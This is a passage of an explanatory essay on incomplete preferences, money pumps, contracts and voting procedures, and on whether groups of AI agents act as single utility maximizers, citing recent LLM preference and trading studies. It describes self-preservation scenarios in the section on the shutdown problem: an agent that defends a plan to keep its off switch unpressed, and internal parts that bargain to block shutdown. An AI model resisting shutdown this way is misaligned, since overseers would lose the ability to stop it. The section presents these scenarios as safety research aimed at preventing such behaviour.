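| Weather | Cost of delivery to the grower | Value of delivery to the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Light frost | $8 | $12 |
| Hard frost | $20 | $24 |
| Flood | $30 | $40 |

Then a flood comes, which the contract doesn't mention. Without the frost clause, two people who both think an even split is fair would settle on $35. With it, the grower can point to a light frost, when $16 brings a profit of $8, and argue that a flood should pay at least as well. Adding half of the extra gain from delivery brings the price to $41, which the grower lowers to $40 because the restaurant wouldn't pay more than delivery is worth. The restaurant can point to a hard frost, when the grower loses $4, and by the same reasoning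 arrive at $29, which it raises to $30 to cover the grower's cost. They may still compromise on $35, but each now feels cheated of $5.

In Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's model, people who feel cheated do their part grudgingly. If each dollar of resentment costs the other side 50 cents, half of the $10 gain is lost. Changing the $16 charge can shrink the disagreement but can't remove it. If floods are much more common than frosts, the contract is better without the clause. But if the two sides would have quarrelled just as badly over the flood without the clause, it is better to include it, because it at least saves them from arguing about frost.

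This explanation depends on resentment and on people choosing whichever comparison suits them. More capable traders might have neither habit, so it is weak evidence against Soares. Jean Tirole's explanation, which Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart summarize, is harder to dismiss. In his 2009 model, people know that they may have overlooked a better design for what they are trading, and can spend resources on thinking harder. If they think little, the contract is incomplete and they will probably have to renegotiate it. But they can also think too much, spending resources just to avoid being in a weak position later. Cleverer traders would need less effort to think through the same trade, but they would also face more complicated trades, and at some point another hour of planning would use more resources than it saved.

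A joint utility function ranks the options in every situation, including floods, without a list of events. But somebody still has to work out which option it ranks highest and convince the others that the calculation is right. A court can check whether a grower delivered the mushrooms much more easily than it can check whether delivering them maximized 0.6 times one person's expected utility plus 0.4 times another's.

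Soares's claim is strongest for large gains that the traders can foresee and whose terms they can check, such as the coin toss between two offers of $1,000,000. It is weaker for the many small and unforeseen gains that a group would also have to collect to act as a single maximizer in everything.

### Procedures instead of a joint utility function

Ngo concludes that members who can't verify one another's honesty should agree on an incentive-compatible decision procedure, meaning one that each member does best by following. Ngo's example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. Nobody has to report a utility function or agree on weights, and the cutter has a reason to make the pieces equal.

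The rule guarantees each person half by their own standards, but it doesn't make honest halving the best strategy or ensure an efficient result. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and Bob cares only about vanilla. If Alice cuts between the flavours, Bob takes the vanilla and she gets half of the cake's value. But if she knows his tastes, she can put slightly more than half of the vanilla in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first, and she keeps almost three-quarters of the value. If Bob cuts without knowing Alice's tastes, he may put half of each flavour in each piece. He then ends up with chocolate that only Alice wants, which is a missed gain unless they trade afterwards.

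Other procedures on Ngo's list include giving each member one type of decision, choosing a member at random for each decision, and voting. All of them still work in situations that nobody foresaw when the members agreed to them. Ngo suggests that a group might combine several, using a prediction market to settle what it expects, auctions to decide whose plan it carries out, and votes to decide what it values.

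Ngo favours deciding votes by random ballot, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose two members with one vote each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a compromise at 0.7. If each votes for their favourite, each expects 0.5, so both gain by agreeing to vote for the compromise. Ngo acknowledges that members who expect to bargain like this can start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

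A group that runs on procedures need not have a utility function, but it can still be money-pumped. Majority voting, for example, let an outsider take three apples from Alice, Bob and Carol, so each procedure needs its own test. Ngo describes the resulting "coalitional agents" as a research programme, and hopes to show that members who bargained over procedures under ideal conditions would arrive at something like the combination of markets, auctions and votes, though nobody has yet proved this.

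In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks what would hold the parts of one agent to their agreements when no outsider enforces them. Later versions of the agent may find that an earlier, more ignorant version made a very burdensome promise. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its predecessors' promises can't expect its successors to keep its own, so all of them gain from a habit of loyalty. Ngo compares this to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against the benefits of central power. This reasoning applies to members who expect to make more promises to one another, such as a state that has lost a vote in Congress. It doesn't give the castaway who has lost the toss for the only seat a reason to accept the result.

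## Avoiding losses by planning instead of completing preferences

A group can avoid these losses by adopting a joint utility function, but it has to agree on weights, get honest reports from its members and hold them to the deal. Elliott Thornley has proposed a less demanding way, which is to leave some pairs of options unranked and plan ahead. A single agent needs only memory and foresight to do this, but a market's plans often also require somebody to accept a trade they would rather refuse.

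### Losing a dollar and missing a dollar

Recall the person who cannot rank teaching in a home town against cooking on a ship, even if one of the jobs pays a dollar more. In the single-souring money pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, this person starts with the better-paid teaching job and may get two offers:

```
Holding teaching + $1
├── refuse the ship job .......... teaching + $1
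└── swap for the ship job
    ├── keep it .................. ship job
    └── swap for teaching ........ teaching (a dollar lost)
```

In the single-sweetening pump, the person starts with the ordinary teaching job, and the better-paid one comes last:

```
Holding teaching
├── refuse the ship job .......... teaching (a dollar missed)
└── swap for the ship job
    ├── keep it .................. ship job
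    └── swap for teaching + $1 ... teaching + $1
```

Someone who follows the veto rule refuses the ship job in both trees. They lose nothing in the first, but in the second they miss the extra dollar they would have gained by swapping twice. Someone who tosses a coin at each offer loses a dollar a quarter of the time in the first tree and misses the extra dollar half the time in the second.

The person's preferences don't force either mistake. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls the first pump non-forcing and accepts that it is a poor way to exploit anyone. The person may keep the ship job, in which case the exploiter has only exchanged one job for another.

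### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley's policy is never to choose anything worse than an option one has already declined. In the first tree, a person who has declined the better-paid teaching job will not accept the ordinary one, so they keep the ship job. They still don't rank the ordinary teaching job against the ship job, and could take either if they faced that choice without having declined anything.

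Thornley argues that this policy never makes people act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know which offers are coming, and they reason backwards from the last one. Suppose a person has declined X and now has to choose between Y and Z:

1. The policy rules out Y only if X is better than Y.
2. Giving up Y goes against a preference only if Y is better than Z.
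3. In that case X is also better than Z, so declining X could only have led to something worse. A person who looked ahead would not have declined it.

The policy doesn't help in the second tree. A person who keeps the ordinary teaching job never reaches the offer with the extra dollar, and the only job they have declined is the ship job, which is no better. To avoid this mistake, they have to compare whole plans at the start.

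A person can avoid losses by following the Caprice Rule, which is to consider every utility function that fits their preferences, adopt any plan that is best according to at least one of them, and stick to it. All these functions rank the better-paid teaching job above the ordinary one, so refusing the first offer in the second tree is never the best plan. Some rank the ship job highest and others the better-paid teaching job, so the person can aim for either on a whim.

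The Caprice Rule may be too strict. Bradley objects in *Pick the sugar* that similar rules never allow a compromise. Suppose someone judges three jobs by pay and by free time, using one utility function for each. One job pays the most, another leaves the most free time, and the third comes second in both respects. Neither function ranks the third job first, so the Caprice Rule forbids choosing it, even though neither of the other jobs is better on both pay and free time.

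### Petersen's rule and what it guarantees

Sami Petersen's rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Dynamic Strong Maximality, allows this compromise and avoids the mistakes in both trees. At each choice, the agent does the following:

1. List the plans that are still open, and cross out any plan that is worse than another on the list.
2. Cross out any plan that is exactly as good as one already crossed out, and repeat until nothing changes. If preferences are transitive, this removes nothing new.
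3. Cross out any remaining plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier choice.
4. Follow any plan that is left.

In the first tree, swapping twice is worse than refusing the first offer, so the agent never adopts that plan. If the agent reaches the second offer anyway, the third step rules out the ordinary teaching job. In the second tree, refusing the first offer is worse than swapping twice, so the agent accepts the ship job and then either keeps it or swaps again.

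Petersen proves that this rule protects an agent from both certain losses and missed gains. The proofs need less than full transitivity. They require only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference. How general the guarantee is depends on how the agent looks ahead:

- An agent may make a fresh plan at every choice without predicting whether it will stick to it. When it knows the whole tree, it ends up with an option that is not worse than any other it could have reached. The guarantee extends to chance events as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
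- An agent may instead reason backwards from its last choice. Petersen's guarantee then holds even if the probabilities do depend on the agent's later plans, as they would if somebody predicted its choices and set the prizes accordingly. Without the rule's memory of earlier options, this agent could still miss a certain gain.
- An agent may simply carry out its first plan whatever happens. It avoids these mistakes as long as the first plan was a good one.

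Under uncertainty, the guarantee applies to the plan's prospects at the time the agent chooses it, so a good plan can still turn out badly by chance.

### Whether planning fills the gaps anyway

An agent that keeps refusing options because of its past choices might gradually come to behave as if it ranked everything. Petersen calls this trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows the decision tree. For example, a mule may be unable to rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but its first steps don't show that it prefers hay, because it was free to choose either.

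The result is different when an offer comes as a surprise. Suppose the person expects only one choice, between the ship job and the teaching job with an extra dollar, and takes the ship job. Then somebody unexpectedly offers to swap it for the teaching job without the extra dollar. The person can't rank these two jobs, but an extended version of Petersen's rule requires them to refuse, because they could have had the teaching job with the dollar. To this extent, the surprise makes them act as if they preferred the ship job.

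Petersen proves limits on this drift for trees without chance events. If a surprise only rearranges options that the agent already knew about, there is no drift. If it adds new options, we can sometimes sort all the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. In that case, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. For example, if the options are teaching jobs and ship jobs at several salaries, the agent can always choose freely between the best teaching job and the best ship job.

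This last result doesn't apply to many markets. John and David cannot rank mushroom against anchovy, but they prefer their shared favourite to both, so the pizzas don't divide into separate classes. Allocations don't divide this way either, because for any two unranked allocations, one that gives everyone more of everything is better than both. Petersen has another result that doesn't require separate classes. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it can still choose freely among its options when they are all unranked against one another and none is worse than something it could have had.

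In the comments on Petersen's work, Wentworth objected that if an agent picks a plan at the start and follows it, it will behave from then on as if its preferences were complete. The gaps in its preferences would then disappear all at once instead of gradually. Petersen replied that an agent facing the same choice again might choose differently, so one choice doesn't reveal a preference.

Wentworth's objection is strong if the agent foresees the repeated choices. Suppose the person will choose between the ship job and the better-paid teaching job this year, and between the ship job and the ordinary teaching job next year, and doesn't care which kind of job comes first. If they take the ship job this year and the ordinary teaching job next year, they get a year of each. If they take the better-paid teaching job this year and the ship job next year, they get the same plus an extra dollar, so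 a planner rules out the first sequence. Each of the three remaining sequences fits some complete ranking, although the person's preferences don't determine which sequence they follow.

The same reasoning applies to the pizza contract. If John and David were two sides of one person, both sides would do better under the contract than under the vetoes, so Petersen's rule would reject the vetoes even if nobody signed a contract. An agent can therefore get the gains from a contract by planning, but it also behaves more like a maximizer while it follows the plan. It still doesn't need to fill in every ranking before it knows which choices it will face.

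### Swaps that the agent does not object to

One critic of Thornley argued that an opponent can money-pump an agent by swapping goods the agent doesn't rank, because the agent has no reason to object to a swap in either direction. But the agent also has the option to refuse. Thornley's agent may trade the better-paid teaching job for the ship job, and it then refuses the one swap that would complete the loss. An agent that follows the veto rule refuses even the first swap.

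Another reader asked how a policy of always keeping the ship job in this situation differs from preferring it to the teaching job. Thornley answered that it depends on what "preference" means. If it means reliably choosing one option over another, the policy creates a preference in that situation, but if it also means using opportunities to make that option more likely, the policy may not create one. Thornley added that filling a gap in one's preferences only when a choice requires it is different from filling every gap in advance.

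The reader then suggested offering lotteries instead of jobs. Suppose the person gives up the better-paid teaching job and must choose between two lotteries. The first has a 90% chance of ordinary teaching and a 10% chance of the ship job, and the second has these chances reversed. Someone who takes the first lottery has missed a better plan that uses a random draw:

- With probability 8/9, keep the better-paid teaching job.
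- With probability 1/9, give it up and take the second lottery.

The chance of the ship job is still 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.1, and most of the remaining 90% is now the chance of teaching with an extra dollar. A planner who can draw lots would notice this, but someone who only compares the final choice with jobs already declined might not. So the reader's example shows that memory must be combined with planning, at least when there are lotteries.

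Wentworth also doubts that decision trees are the right model. A tree has a last choice, and drawing it requires knowing which offers could come, whereas a trader on an exchange gets a stream of offers with no obvious end. Petersen's chance events cover offers the agent can assign odds to, and the results about surprises cover offers it never imagined, but Petersen left combining the two for later work.

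Trees also grow quickly. With five toppings, there are 125 possible sequences of three offers and about 95 trillion sequences of 20. No agent could check every plan for a tree that large, so a real agent would need shortcuts that the theorems do not cover. Expected-utility maximizers have the same problem, since they would also have to work out the best plan.

### What the theorems assume

Writers on AI safety have often cited theorems for the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk avoidable losses. Thornley checked those theorems and concluded that none of them establishes the claim. The main ones are:

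- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects expected utility with the four axioms, but is silent on what happens to an agent that violates them.
- Leonard Savage's theorem is similar, but derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. It too assumes Completeness and does not mention losses.
- The complete class theorem does concern losses. It covers policies for choosing actions in response to observations. If no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, then the policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

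The proof of the complete class theorem needs Completeness at its first step, which represents each policy as a list of numbers showing how good its results are in each circumstance. A flat boundary then separates the lists the agent can achieve from better ones, and the slope of the boundary gives the probabilities. If the agent leaves some results unranked, no single number can show how good each result is, so the first step fails.

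Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities can accept bets that guarantee a loss. These arguments constrain the agent's beliefs but do not rule out incomplete preferences.

The critic who proposed the swaps suggested combining money pumps with the complete class theorem. If money pumps established Completeness and Transitivity, the theorem would supply the rest of the argument. Thornley replied that the usual money pump rules out only cyclic preferences, and Transitivity requires more than that. Suppose someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z but cannot rank X against Z. An exploiter could offer them a choice between X and Z, and if they picked Z, charge a penny to swap Z for Y and another to swap Y for X. Someone who foresees these swaps knows that picking Z leads to X less two cents, so they pick X at the start.

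Gustafsson, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money pump for Transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete. Completeness therefore matters both in its own right and because the argument for Transitivity depends on it. Continuity has no true money pump in any case. The closest thing to one in Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) is an agent that pays a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on. Paying a fixed price to avoid ever smaller risks may be foolish, but it isn't a certain loss. Bales nevertheless suspects that the pump for Completeness works when the aim is to predict how AI systems behave, but doesn't argue for this at length.

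### Gustafsson's argument for Completeness

Gustafsson's 2022 book contains the most careful money-pump argument for Completeness. In the tree where the person can lose a dollar, it goes as follows:

1. It is irrational to end up with the ordinary teaching job after giving up the better-paid one, if the person knew which offers were coming.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices in it is irrational.
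3. Taking the ordinary teaching job at the second offer is not irrational, because the person has no preference between the two jobs still available.
4. So the irrational choice was accepting the ship job in the first place.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person actually does later. So accepting the ship job was irrational even if the person goes on to keep it.

Gustafsson uses the resulting rule of precaution to construct a longer pump that forces the person to pay. A reader of Thornley's essay found the rule hard to accept, since it requires people to avoid a harmless choice just because they could make a mistake later, even if they are certain they won't.

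The crucial third step relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the choices and outcomes still ahead can affect whether a choice is rational. An agent that follows Thornley's policy violates this principle, because what it declined earlier affects what it accepts now. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes this objection in its title.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends the principle by comparing the lost job to a sunk cost, which should not affect a decision about what to do next. But Gustafsson accepts that the argument would fail if breaking one's own tie-breaking rule were irrational.

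Bradley suggests how such a rule could be reasonable, using a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden. On Monday you put $50 in either a box with tickets for a safari or a box with tickets for a diving holiday. On Tuesday you choose which box to keep. You can't rank the holidays, even with the $50 added to one. If you put the money with the safari and then take the diving holiday, you could have had the same holiday and the $50 by putting the money in the diving box.

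Bradley proposes treating Monday's choice as a tie-breaker. On Tuesday your preferences don't settle which box to take, but you have to take one, so you may as well honour the commitment. This answers the worry about sunk costs, because the tie-breaker never outweighs a preference about the future.

Even if Decision-Tree Separability is a requirement of rationality, a machine that violates it by taking its past choices into account loses no money by doing so. Competition would therefore not eliminate this behavior, so Gustafsson's argument only weakly supports the prediction that capable machines will rank every pair of options.

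### Preferring a gamble without preferring its prizes

Recent work on incomplete preferences asks when a person should prefer one gamble to another. In Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, the central case is a choice like this one:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain toss | teaching | ship job |
| Sweetened toss | ship job + $1 | teaching + $1 |

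The sweetened toss gives the same chance of each job as the plain toss, plus a dollar either way. But however the coin lands, the person will not prefer what the sweetened toss gives to what the plain toss would have given. Some philosophers conclude that the person need not prefer the sweetened toss.

Francis and Gustafsson disagree. Their argument introduces an awful job that is worse than both of the others in every respect. Consider four draws from three equally likely tickets:

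| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | teaching | ship job | awful job |
| Draw 2 | awful job | ship job | teaching |
| Draw 3 | ship job | awful job | teaching |
| Draw 4 | ship job | teaching | awful job |

Each draw after the first swaps the awful job with one other job from the draw before. The person can compare the awful job with both of the others, so they should not care which ticket carries which of the two swapped jobs. All four draws are therefore equally good. Draws 1 and 4 give the same result on ticket 3, so we can ignore that ticket. They differ only in that teaching and the ship job trade places on the other two. So the person should not care which side of a coin brings which job, and they should prefer a toss that adds a dollar to both sides.

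This conclusion affects whether a single agent should accept Wentworth and Lorell's contract. In their example with at most one offer, the contract replaces some mushroom pizzas with anchovy and some anchovy pizzas with pepperoni. Neither replacement is an improvement in itself, because the committee can't rank either pair. A single agent that compared only what happened in each case could therefore reject the contract. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, the agent should instead compare the overall chance of getting each pizza and prefer the contract, since it makes pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely.

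Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, defends a limit on such reasoning. The principle, Negative Dominance, is that a person should prefer one gamble to another only if some result of the first is better than some result of the second. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone gains four apples and loses two oranges, or gains four oranges and loses two apples. On average they gain one of each, which they would like, but they can't rank either result against keeping what they have. Since neither result is better than not trading, Negative Dominance implies that they should not prefer the gamble.

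Lederman proves that this principle conflicts with Independence if people have certain natural gaps in their preferences, and develops a consistent theory that gives up Independence. The principle allows a preference for the sweetened toss, because teaching with an extra dollar is better than teaching without it. Francis and Gustafsson reject the principle with a counterexample. A job with $160,000 and 35 days of holiday may be preferable to an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, since the gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days. A person could prefer the job to the gamble without preferring it to either possible result, which the principle forbids.

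A market can violate Negative Dominance because its members want different things. If Alice cares only about apples and Bob only about oranges, and each values every piece of their preferred fruit equally, both will accept the coin toss because each expects to gain one piece. After the toss, one of them has lost two pieces and wishes they had refused. Petersen's results under uncertainty apply to agents represented by a set of functions that work much like Alice and Bob, so they don't cover an agent that follows Lederman's principle.

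### Why a plan is not enough for a market

The veto rule already protects a market from the money pump that would lose it a dollar. The market can still miss gains, as it did with Soares's two offers. The first takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and the second takes two mushrooms from Bob and gives Alice three peppers.

Suppose they are in state 1 of the pepper market, where Alice is the richer trader, and side payments are impossible until both offers have passed. Their utilities would be:

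| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 4.286 | 3.035 |
| Accept only the first | 4.278 | 3.078 |
| Accept both, then Alice gives Bob a pepper | 4.294 | 3.067 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the full plan to refusing every offer. But once Bob has his two mushrooms, he does better by vetoing the second offer. Alice can foresee this, so she vetoes the first. Bob has a similar worry, because Alice would rather keep the third pepper than hand it over. Even though both understand the plan, they can't carry it out without some way to bind themselves to it.

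The person choosing between jobs doesn't have this problem. After swapping the ordinary teaching job for the ship job, they have no preference against swapping again for the better-paid teaching job, so Bradley's tie-breaker is enough to keep them to the plan. The tie-breaker wouldn't keep Bob to his plan, because he strictly prefers to stop.

A market can still follow some plans without a binding agreement. The traders do not need to trust each other if each trade leaves everyone at least as well off as stopping would, or if they make side payments at every step. Otherwise, they need a contract, a reputation or some other reason to keep their word.

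### Keeping an AI agent willing to shut down

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable AI agent that lets people turn it off. Thornley proposes giving the agent preferences only between histories in which it shuts down at the same time. For example, an agent that packs parcels might prefer packing 11 parcels to 10 if it will shut down at noon, and 21 to 20 if it will shut down in the evening. But it has no preference between any history in which it shuts down at noon and any in which it shuts down in the evening.

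Leaving 10 parcels by noon and 20 by evening unranked would work better than making the agent indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would prefer 21 by evening to 10 by noon, so it would have a reason to stop people from pressing the off switch at noon. If the agent does not rank the two histories, an extra parcel need not give it that reason.

The dispute over planning matters for the proposal because if capable agents had to complete their preferences to avoid losses, they would acquire preferences about when to shut down. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives evidence that they don't have to, at least before they choose a plan. Wentworth worried that the agent might then pick a plan that involved keeping the switch unpressed, and defend that plan. Petersen agreed that gaps in the agent's preferences alone do not prevent this. Thornley's proposal therefore adds conditions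 on how the agent handles risk, including, roughly, that it doesn't mind when probability shifts from one shutdown time to another.

Wentworth also pictured the agent as two parts, one that cares only about histories in which people press the switch and another that cares only about the rest. The parts might agree to press the switch when that greatly benefits the first part and to prevent the press when that greatly benefits the second. Petersen replied that the theorems concern a single agent with gaps in its preferences and do not require any such parts. Petersen considers these deals the first major obstacle for anyone who does try to build the agent out of parts.

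## Judging whether a group of AI agents acts as one maximizer

A company may run a hundred copies of a language model on one job, or a hundred people may each send an agent to buy and sell for them. Copies that share a job have no property of their own and no reason to refuse a trade. Agents with different owners start with separate money and different goals, so the question of whether a market acts as one maximizer arises for them.

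Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study agents that share a job. In their example, a designer wants a list of references with a particular balance of topics, but can only describe the topics to the model in broad terms. The designer gives several copies of the model different instructions and combines their lists. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that combining outputs can give the designer results that no instruction to a single copy could produce. But the designer chose the group's goal, so its members have no welfare weights to agree on and no contract to enforce.

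Members of a group can share a goal and still not act as one. Suppose two robots have to meet at one of two doors. Meeting at the left door is worth 1 to both, meeting at the right door is worth 2, and missing each other is worth nothing. If each expects the other to go to the left door, each does best by going there too, and they get 1. A single maximizer controlling both robots would always send them to the right door. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses a game with these payoffs to show that two agents with the same utility function may not count as one agent. The robots would count as one agent if each chose its door on the assumption that the other would adapt.

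### When one decision maker predicts the group

Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test for any group, whoever owns its members. It starts with a detailed model in which every member has its own decision rule, and looks for a simpler model with a single decision maker. The group counts as one agent if two conditions hold:

- The simpler model makes the same predictions as the detailed one, both when nobody interferes and after every intervention that the simpler model covers. An intervention changes how some part of the system works, such as which results earn a reward.
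- The single decision maker always responds rationally to some utility function. Usually this means that it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, given how everything else works.

A utility function that gives every outcome the same number would fit any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if a change elsewhere in the system would sometimes change how the agent responds to the same observations.

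The main example is the actor-critic design, which is common in machine learning. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor is optimized for high estimates from the critic, and the critic is optimized for accurate estimates, so neither is optimized for the reward itself.

Suppose the system drives a delivery robot, which arrives on time 80% of the time when it takes the main road and 20% when it takes a side street. It receives a reward for 90% of on-time deliveries and 10% of late ones.

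1. The critic's best estimate for the main road is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74. For the side street it is (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.26.
2. The actor takes the main road, because its estimate is higher.
3. Now someone reverses the rewards, so that lateness pays 90% of the time and punctuality 10%. The critic's two estimates change places, and the actor takes the side street.
4. A single agent that maximized the reward would have made the same choice both times.

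Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for all such probabilities. But their simpler model leaves out the critic, so it doesn't cover interventions on the critic. If someone froze the critic's estimates before reversing the rewards, the robot would stay on the main road, while the one-agent model would wrongly predict that it takes the side street.

They also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. First, no member's decision rule changes when other parts of the system change. Second, the simpler model keeps every distinction between the situations that the members observe. Third, every change one could make in the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

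Gode and Sunder's random bidders had fixed rules of this sort. Their markets captured nearly all the gains from trade, but the bidders would have bid the same way if someone had started confiscating everything the buyers bought. A market can therefore be highly efficient without being an agent in this sense. The proposition is less useful for AI agents that change their approach when the consequences change.

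Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to test how well a one-agent model fits under different voting rules. Citizens voted on how much their own country would pollute. They benefited from some pollution at home but disliked the world total. Interventions, which could represent taxes or advocacy, made citizens want to pollute less. The researchers predicted each country's pollution by treating it as a single maximizer, and compared the errors with those from assuming that the interventions had no effect.

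| Voting rule | Error with one agent per country | Error if nothing changed | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments that reward honest reports | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Randomly chosen dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result follows largely from the design, because that rule maximizes the sum of the citizens' utilities, which has the same mathematical form as the country model's utility function. The median vote is a better test because it doesn't add up utilities. The failure under a random dictator is partly due to the random draw, because nobody could predict from the citizens' preferences who would be picked.

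The simulation also let each country's utility function change when its citizens' preferences changed. If we allowed this for a market, the test would be too easy to pass, because we could reset Alice's welfare weight after every transfer of wealth and fit the pepper market again. To test whether the market has one lasting goal, we have to require that its utility function stay the same when money moves between members.

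### Pooling what the members expect

The parts of a group might also be inside a single neural network. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each part by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes. They assume that a part favours the outcomes it expects, and define its utility from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. They chose this measure because language models are trained on a similar one, the log-probability of the text they have to predict.

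The members' probabilities can be combined with a linear pool or a logarithmic pool. A linear pool takes their weighted average. For each outcome, a logarithmic pool raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results, then rescales these products so that they add up to 1 across all outcomes. A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own.

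Suppose Alice and Bob are two such parts with equal weights, and the outcomes are three pizzas:

| | Alice | Bob | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared favourite | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90.8% |
| Pepperoni | 7% | 3% | 5% | 4.6% |
| Mushroom | 3% | 7% | 5% | 4.6% |

Alice and Bob each have an expected utility of −0.386 under their own probabilities, −0.403 under the linear pool and −0.381 under the logarithmic pool. Both gain from the logarithmic pool because multiplying their probabilities makes the pizzas they disagree about less likely and their shared favourite more likely.

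This requires a good deal of agreement. If Alice had given the three pizzas 60%, 30% and 10%, and Bob had given them 60%, 10% and 30%, both would have been worse off under the logarithmic pool. Lee and colleagues prove that when there are at least three outcomes, there are groups of every size whose members can all gain, but that for some groups no weights would make every member gain.

With only two outcomes, the members can never all gain, because the pool's probability for an outcome lies between Alice's and Bob's. If both think the same outcome is more likely, the pool makes it less likely than the more confident member wants. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

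The members can never all gain from a linear pool either, however many outcomes there are. An average of different distributions is more spread out than those distributions are on average, so the weighted sum of the members' gains is negative and at least one member loses.

When Alice and Bob bet on rain, the ticket price was the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs (a linear pool). By Lee and colleagues' measure, they could not both have gained by adopting that price as their shared belief. Yet each expected to profit from the bet, because they kept their own beliefs and money. The theorems therefore apply to parts that must act on one set of probabilities, and don't show that traders with separate property would lose by trading with each other.

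### How consistent single models are

A group of AI agents may also have inconsistent preferences because its members do. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They offered each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers.

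The larger models looked more like maximizers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

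*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later found a similarly good fit for choices between two options. It fitted utilities for seven models on religion, animals, countries and policy. On average, these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting.

These tests don't establish Completeness, because the models had to pick one option from each pair even if they couldn't rank them. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a better test would be to slightly improve one of the options.

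Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did something close to this. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if improving the statement never made the model choose it less often. Three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed this share of comparisons:

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
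|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict, since a dip from 50% to 48% at one step counts as a failure. An agent that tossed a coin whenever it couldn't rank two options would also fail almost every time, because chance alone would produce a dip somewhere in seven steps. So the failures don't show whether a model's preferences are inconsistent or incomplete, only that its choices can fit a utility function well on a fixed list of options and still become erratic when the options change.

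Coherence also depends on what the choice is about. Mikaelson (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models trade-offs involving subjects such as shutdown, deletion and loss of computing power. Preferences were coherent in only five of the 48 combinations of model and subject, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. Thornley's shutdown proposal would require much more orderly preferences about shutdown than these.

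An agent that trades for someone else also has to work out what that person wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models' judgments of a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. The judgments were too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarize faithfully. An agent that set its prices by such judgments might buy something at one price and sell it back at a lower one, even if the preferences of the person it trades for were consistent.

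### What happens when agents trade

Experiments have begun to show how often trading agents miss gains. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers valued a unit at amounts from $0.75 to $3.25, and eleven sellers had costs over the same range. Each agent knew only its own value or cost and could trade once per round. In a perfectly efficient round, about six pairs would trade at around $2, for a total gain of $7.50.

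| Model behind all the traders | Share of the possible gain captured, by round |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36–67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58–83% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79–91% |

In their worst round, the GPT-5.4 traders captured about $2.70 on average and missed $4.80. An outsider who could trade with them at the end of the round might have collected almost all of the $4.80.

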